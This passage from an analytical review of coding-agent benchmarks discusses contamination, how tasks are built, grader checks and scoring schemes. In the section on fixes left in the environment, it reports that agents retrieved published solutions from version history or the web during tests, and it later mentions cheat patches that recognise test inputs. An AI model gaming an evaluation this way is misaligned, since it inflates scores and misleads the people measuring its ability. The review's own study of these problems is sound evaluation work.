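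Private code gives stronger protection against contamination. SWE-Bench Pro has a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 startups' codebases, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 9.1%, compared with 42.7% on the public set. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the model also scored far lower on the public set under the limit of $2 per task.

| Model | Public, main results | Public, $2 limit | Commercial |
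|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Deng and colleagues don't give the spending limit for the commercial runs. The scores suggest that it was also $2, since the commercial results cover the same models as the public runs with that limit and rank them in nearly the same order. If so, Claude Sonnet 4's gap is 8.5 points instead of 33.6, and the spending limit accounts for about three quarters of the original gap.

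The remaining gaps, from 1 to 10 points, still don't separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of working in company codebases. Comparing two different sets of projects can't rule out that explanation. The models may also do worse on the private code because it is unfamiliar, even if they never saw the fixes for the public tasks.

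The same problem affects Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which tests current models on code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 38.8%, but it scored 99.1% on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro's public set. Memory could explain some of that difference, but Real-SWE's tasks are also a different kind of work. In one, the agent must correct the tax on every invoice a billing service issues, using two outside services and rules that differ between businesses. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so replacing one could change a model's score by up to ten points.

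### Fixes left in the environment

Some agents have found the published fix during the test, in version history left in the task environment or on the web. When Cursor, a maker of coding tools, reran Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without access to that history or the internet, its score fell by 14 points, according to Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026).

The 63% in that title is the share of the model's successes in which it had retrieved an existing fix. Losing all of those successes would have lowered the score of a model near the top of the ranking by far more than 14 points, so the model must have been able to solve many of those tasks without the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. A frontier model copied the reference solution on 351 tasks but still solved 237 of them when it could no longer reach GitHub.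 Copying therefore added at most 114 tasks, or about 16 points, to its score. The paper also cites a test on SWE-Bench Pro Verified in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 removes the fixes from the version history and lets an agent connect only to the model that runs it. It also repairs or discards 480 of the original 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks under these conditions, so leading models no longer need to look up the answers. They may still have memorized some answers in training, which blocking the network can't undo. SWE-Bench Pro has 858 similar tasks that were kept private to check for this. If those tasks received the same repairs, a much lower score on them than on the public tasks would suggest that models had memorized the public answers.

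## Tasks written for the benchmark by models or engineers

Benchmark builders can avoid relying on published fixes by writing their own tasks for a real codebase. They can break working code, reword an issue, generate the tests, or ask an engineer for a change that nobody has made yet. They then have to show that the task resembles real work, because it doesn't come from a fix that a project merged.

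### Breaking code that works

SWE-bench starts from an old pull request and then needs an environment for the code of that time. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order. They had an agent install the latest version of a project and then inserted bugs into it. From 128 Python repositories they made 50,137 tasks for about $1,360 and 20 hours of one person's work. The tasks were meant for training, but a benchmark builder could use the same five methods:

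- **Modify:** a model rewrites a function with a subtle error, such as `<` in place of `<=`.
- **Rewrite:** a model sees only a function's first line and description and writes the body again. Nobody asks for a bug, but the new version often has one.
- **Rule:** a program makes a fixed kind of change, such as deleting a loop or swapping the two branches of a condition.
- **Combine:** a program merges several bugs from the same file or folder.
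- **Reverse:** a model undoes a real pull request in today's code.

A script keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one passing test fail. The last column of the table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on 1,000 random tasks of each kind, assuming one run per task.

| Method | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks | Median lines changed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 | 80.2% |
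| Rule | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 | 74.5% |
| Reverse | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 | 55.7% |
| Rewrite | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 | 50.7% |
| Combine | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 | – |

Bugs made by reversing pull requests are the closest to real ones. When the team tried to recreate 100 of SWE-bench's Django tasks this way, they succeeded with 92, and 84 of those broke exactly the same tests as the original. The cheapest bugs to make were much easier for Claude than the reversed pull requests. Claude would score about 73% on a benchmark that mixed the four measured kinds of bug in SWE-smith's proportions, 18 points more than on one made only of reversed pull requests.

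Yang and colleagues also used a model trained on 1,699 human ratings to compare the difficulty of the tasks, counting an easy task as 1, a medium one as 5 and a hard one as 9. SWE-bench averaged 5.01, and the inserted bugs averaged between 5.27 and 5.72, depending on the method. Claude solved fewer tasks as the rated difficulty rose, from 58.6% of the easy ones to 41.0% of the medium ones and 17.0% of the hard ones. At that rate, the 0.45 spread in average ratings between methods would correspond to a difference of about 2 percentage points in solve rate, but the actual difference was 30. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that inserted bugs are as hard as real ones.

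A language model writes the issue for each bug after reading the change, one failing test and the test output. To see how much the wording matters, the team tested Claude on 600 reversed pull requests with four kinds of problem statement. Claude solved 55% with a model-written issue, about as many as with the original issue text (53%). It solved 43% with a fixed template and 65% with the failing test and its output.

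SWE-smith has no hidden tests. The failing tests stay in the repository, where an agent can run them, so anyone building a benchmark from it would have to remove them first. Memorization is also still a problem, because the correct fix for an inserted bug is usually the original code, which is public.

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes making the bugs more natural by training a model on real fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into faulty code. Bugs from the method's two versions were judged more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of comparisons, a modest advantage.

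### Requests as users type them

Real issues are also unlike most requests to a coding assistant, because they contain much more detail. *Saving SWE-bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, turned issues into the kind of request that users type, but changed several features of the text at once. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, changed them separately. (RealSWE has no connection with Specific Labs' Real-SWE.)

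The team first classified 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the user described only the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link. The same was true of only 7% of the task statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The team then took 381 tasks from those benchmarks, sorted each sentence in their statements by the information it gave, removed what users usually omit, and had GPT-5.4 reword the rest in a casual style.

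With the short requests, the average solve rate of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points. The drops ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 points, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. The solve rate fell by 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for feature requests.

In further runs with four of the models, casual wording alone had no significant effect. Removing the steps to reproduce a bug, the details of the user's system and other background lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Then removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points.

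Kim, Gwon and colleagues conclude that the usual scores overestimate how well models handle real requests. That is probably true of these models, but some of the 6.4 points come from unfair grading, because the hidden tests still require behaviour that the shortened request no longer describes. In a real session, the user could accept a repair that behaves differently or explain what they wanted. The experiment also left out the strongest models of the time, which may be better or worse at inferring the missing details.

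### Generated code and the question of family bias

For DevBench, Kumarappan and colleagues used data on how programmers work but did not release any of the programmers' code. They sampled 50,000 completions from more than a billion, deliberately including many that users had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of these and grouped the difficulties they found into six categories, such as using a specialised library function or continuing from very little context.

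GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 then each wrote 684 tasks, including the surrounding code, a reference completion and hidden tests. Automatic checks and human reviewers reduced the 2,052 candidates to 1,800. The reviewers most often objected that the code was too simple or "textbook-perfect".

The usage data determined DevBench's categories but not how often each one appears. DevBench has 50 tasks for every combination of language and category, and the sample favoured difficult cases. The benchmark's top score of 43.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often completions work in practice.

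A model might do better on code from its own family because it would have written something similar. Suppose each model gains 3 points on tasks written by a model from its own family. If a GPT, a Claude and a DeepSeek model each wrote a third of the tasks, models from those families would gain 1 point overall, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen models would gain nothing. Using three generators instead of one makes the comparison fairer among those three families but still leaves the others at a disadvantage.

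Kumarappan and colleagues tested whether sharing a family with the generator affected a model's score, using a regression that controlled for the tested model, the generator, the language, the category and the completion length. The effect was small and not statistically significant. The model rankings on the three generators' tasks also correlated with each other at 0.91 or higher. These results make a large bias unlikely. A small one is still possible, because the sampling error is about 2.5 points when comparing a model's score on its family's 600 tasks with its score on the other 1,200.

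Benchmark builders can avoid generated code by deleting parts of real projects and asking models to write the missing code. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 58 projects in five languages. A model has to write a single function, a file or the whole project. For whole projects, it gets a written specification, either alone or with an empty skeleton of files and interfaces. The best systems correctly produced 71.7% of the functions, 76.7% of the files and 31.0% of the projects.

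All the tasks come from the same projects, which removes a common source of confusion when comparing small tasks with large ones. But files weren't necessarily easier than functions, because the team ran the coding agents Codex and Claude Code on files but not on functions. Both the systems and the size of the task changed.

### Rebuilding a program from its binary

Models can also write the tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) has 200 tasks in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can use any programming language. The original programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

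Once the team had chosen a repository, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared the task in three steps:

1. **Build the program.** The agent compiles the source code and records the commands it used.
2. **Generate the tests.** The agent studies the source, runs the program on many inputs and turns the results into tests. It keeps adding tests for lines of code that none of them has run. The team discards any test that the original program fails or that a dummy program passes.
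3. **Remove the source.** The agent strips out everything except the documentation and any test files a model couldn't make itself, such as images. The program goes into a new container, where the model can run it but not read it.

The tests ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines in a sample of 100 projects, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. The tests also avoid much of the trouble with hidden names because they check only what the program does. In principle, a model can find any expected output by running the original program with the same input.

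The model still has to know which commands to try. According to the essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, use two commands that don't appear in the documentation the model receives. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands, so if the essay is right, their audit missed these.

One unfair test is enough to make a task practically impossible, because a task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The median task has 770 tests. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and the unfair tests were spread at random, about 54% of tasks of that size would contain at least one. The model's mistakes add up in the same way, so a program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 only 46% of the time.

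None of the nine models tested at launch resolved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks. Only Claude models reached that level on any task, and a Claude model had written the tests. The Claude models may have been better at the work, or they may have tried the same inputs that the test-writing model had chosen. Tests written by another company's model would help show which explanation is right.

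A GPT model resolved a *ProgramBench* task soon after the benchmark's launch, according to Snorkel AI's interview with John Yang. The top score on Mercor's leaderboard, which uses 100 of the benchmark's tasks, is 4.3%.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a separate set of 50 tasks of the same kind, intended to fix duplicate tests, faulty environments, ways to cheat and unfair tests. Five models write tests in up to 15 independent runs, so the tests depend less on any one model. A later step merges tests that check the same thing. Other agents look for faults, repair them or try to exploit the task, and people decide the unclear cases.

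Duplicate tests affect scores when a model gets credit for the share of tests it passes, but not under all-or-nothing grading. With partial credit, if 300 of 1,000 tests check the same help message, a program that only prints that message scores 30%. Vetto both made the changes and argued for them, so an independent audit would be needed to show how many faults remain.

### Change requests written by engineers

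For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote 100 tasks in 87 open-source projects that they already knew. For each task, the engineer picked a recent version of the project and wrote a request that describes the desired result but not how to achieve it. A reviewer had to approve the draft before the engineer built anything. Engineers could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, and they had to write the reference solution without AI. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

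The grader for each task has to pass three checks. It must give the reference solution full marks, and it must give zero both to the untouched code and to a change that only adds a comment. Many tasks also come with control patches that the grader must classify correctly:

| Control patch | Required result | Tasks with one |
|---|---|---|
| A different valid solution | Pass | 35 |
| A cheat, such as code that recognises the test inputs | Fail | 30 |
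| A lazy or empty change | Low score | 42 |

Like FrontierCode's checks, these controls test for both kinds of grading error. But 65 of the tasks have no alternative solution, so an overly strict test could go unnoticed in those tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The rules for discarding runs may also have raised Claude's score. The team excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and never with GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 runs had counted as zero, Claude would have scored about 63.9%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra. Some of the unfinished runs would probably have earned partial marks, so counting them would have lowered Claude's score by less than that.

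The most similar benchmark is Datacurve's DeepSWE, which did well in the company's own audit. It has 113 original tasks from 91 repositories. The tests are based on the task description rather than on a particular fix, and every model uses the same single command-line tool. *SWE-Residual* (2026) reuses 90 of the tasks, which are in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. These 90 tasks include tests of the requested feature and of existing behaviour.

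Four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE in early October 2026. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models' scores spanned almost 35 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth instead of third. The wider spread doesn't prove that ExpertCrowd-SWE measures ability more accurately, because the two benchmarks use different tools and scoring, and ExpertCrowd-SWE's tasks were selected to be hard for current models.

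### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

Most SWE-bench-style benchmarks give a patch either full credit or none. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also reports the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass after the patch is applied. If seven of ten pass, the patch scores 0.70 on this measure and zero on the resolve rate.

ExpertCrowd-SWE uses weights instead of counting tests. If a run meets criterion *i* to the degree *cᵢ*, between 0 and 1, and the criterion has weight *wᵢ*, the run's score is

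$$r = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Two rules can lower the score. If the run fails a blocker, which is an essential criterion, the score is capped, for example at 0.60. If it breaks a gate, which is a basic condition such as not changing the project's own tests, the score is zero. A patch that meets 90% of the criteria by weight could therefore score 0.90, 0.60 or 0, depending on whether it failed a blocker or broke a gate. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it would get zero in every case.

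The next table shows how much the choice matters. All the figures come from the same runs, five per task.

| Model | Average partial credit | Runs with full credit | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
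| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 1.4 times as high as Claude Fable 5.1 with partial credit and three times as high with full credit. Qwen 3.8 Max scores slightly higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with partial credit but lower with full credit. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once than GPT-6 Astra did, but GPT-6 Astra was more likely to solve a task on every attempt, which matters more to someone who can't check several attempts.

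The case for all-or-nothing scoring is that unfinished work may be useless. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether agents can do senior engineers' work, counts a partial pass on any critical point as a failure, because one unsupported claim can make a reader doubt the rest of a report. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of ProgramBench tests a program passes doesn't reliably show how much of the program works, and that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

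Partial credit is more informative when most runs fall just short. Of 165 unfinished DeepSWE solutions that *SWE-Residual* collected from weaker models, 53.3% failed only one to three tests. Partial credit also limits the damage from a faulty test. If a task has ten equally weighted criteria and one is unfair, a correct solution loses a tenth of its credit instead of all of it. But some tests pass before the agent has done anything, so scoring by the share of tests passed gives credit for existing code. ExpertCrowd-SWE avoids this by requiring the untouched repository to score zero.

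An agent with an independent 90% chance of completing each step would finish a ten-step task 35% of the time, and the gap between these two rates grows with the number of steps. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the agent gets full credit at every step. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the task in 17.8% of its runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1%. But over four attempts, Gemini solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once and Claude 24.6%, so the models' ranking depends on the number of attempts.

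### Cost, size and secrecy

SWE-smith's inserted bugs cost about 3 cents each, while FrontierCode's maintainers spent 40 hours on each task. At that rate, writing 100 tasks by hand would take 4,000 hours, so hand-written benchmarks are small. However, their tasks can come from many more projects than SWE-bench's 12, so no single codebase has to dominate the score.

The small number of tasks still makes the scores imprecise. ExpertCrowd-SWE reports a margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.7 points from the choice of tasks and 1.9 points from variation between runs, so writing more tasks would improve the estimate more than repeating the runs. Outsiders can test only the 24 public tasks, where the margin would be about 10 points.

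The other 76 tasks are private, which keeps their solutions and graders out of public training data. Each run still sends the request and parts of the code to the company that operates the model, so the tasks aren't completely secret. The projects themselves are public, so models may have been trained on their code even if they weren't trained on the requested change.

*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) gives some indication of how mined and written tasks compare, because it runs mined tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and written tasks from DeepSWE under the same rules. The highest pass rate was 80.8% on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 57.1% on the DeepSWE tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 65.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and none of the DeepSWE tasks. Tasks that never ran count as failures, so technical problems may explain some of the difference. The rest could be due to models having memorized published fixes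 or to the written tasks being harder. A fairer test would have engineers write new tasks for the projects in SWE-Bench Pro, matched to the mined tasks in size and type of work.
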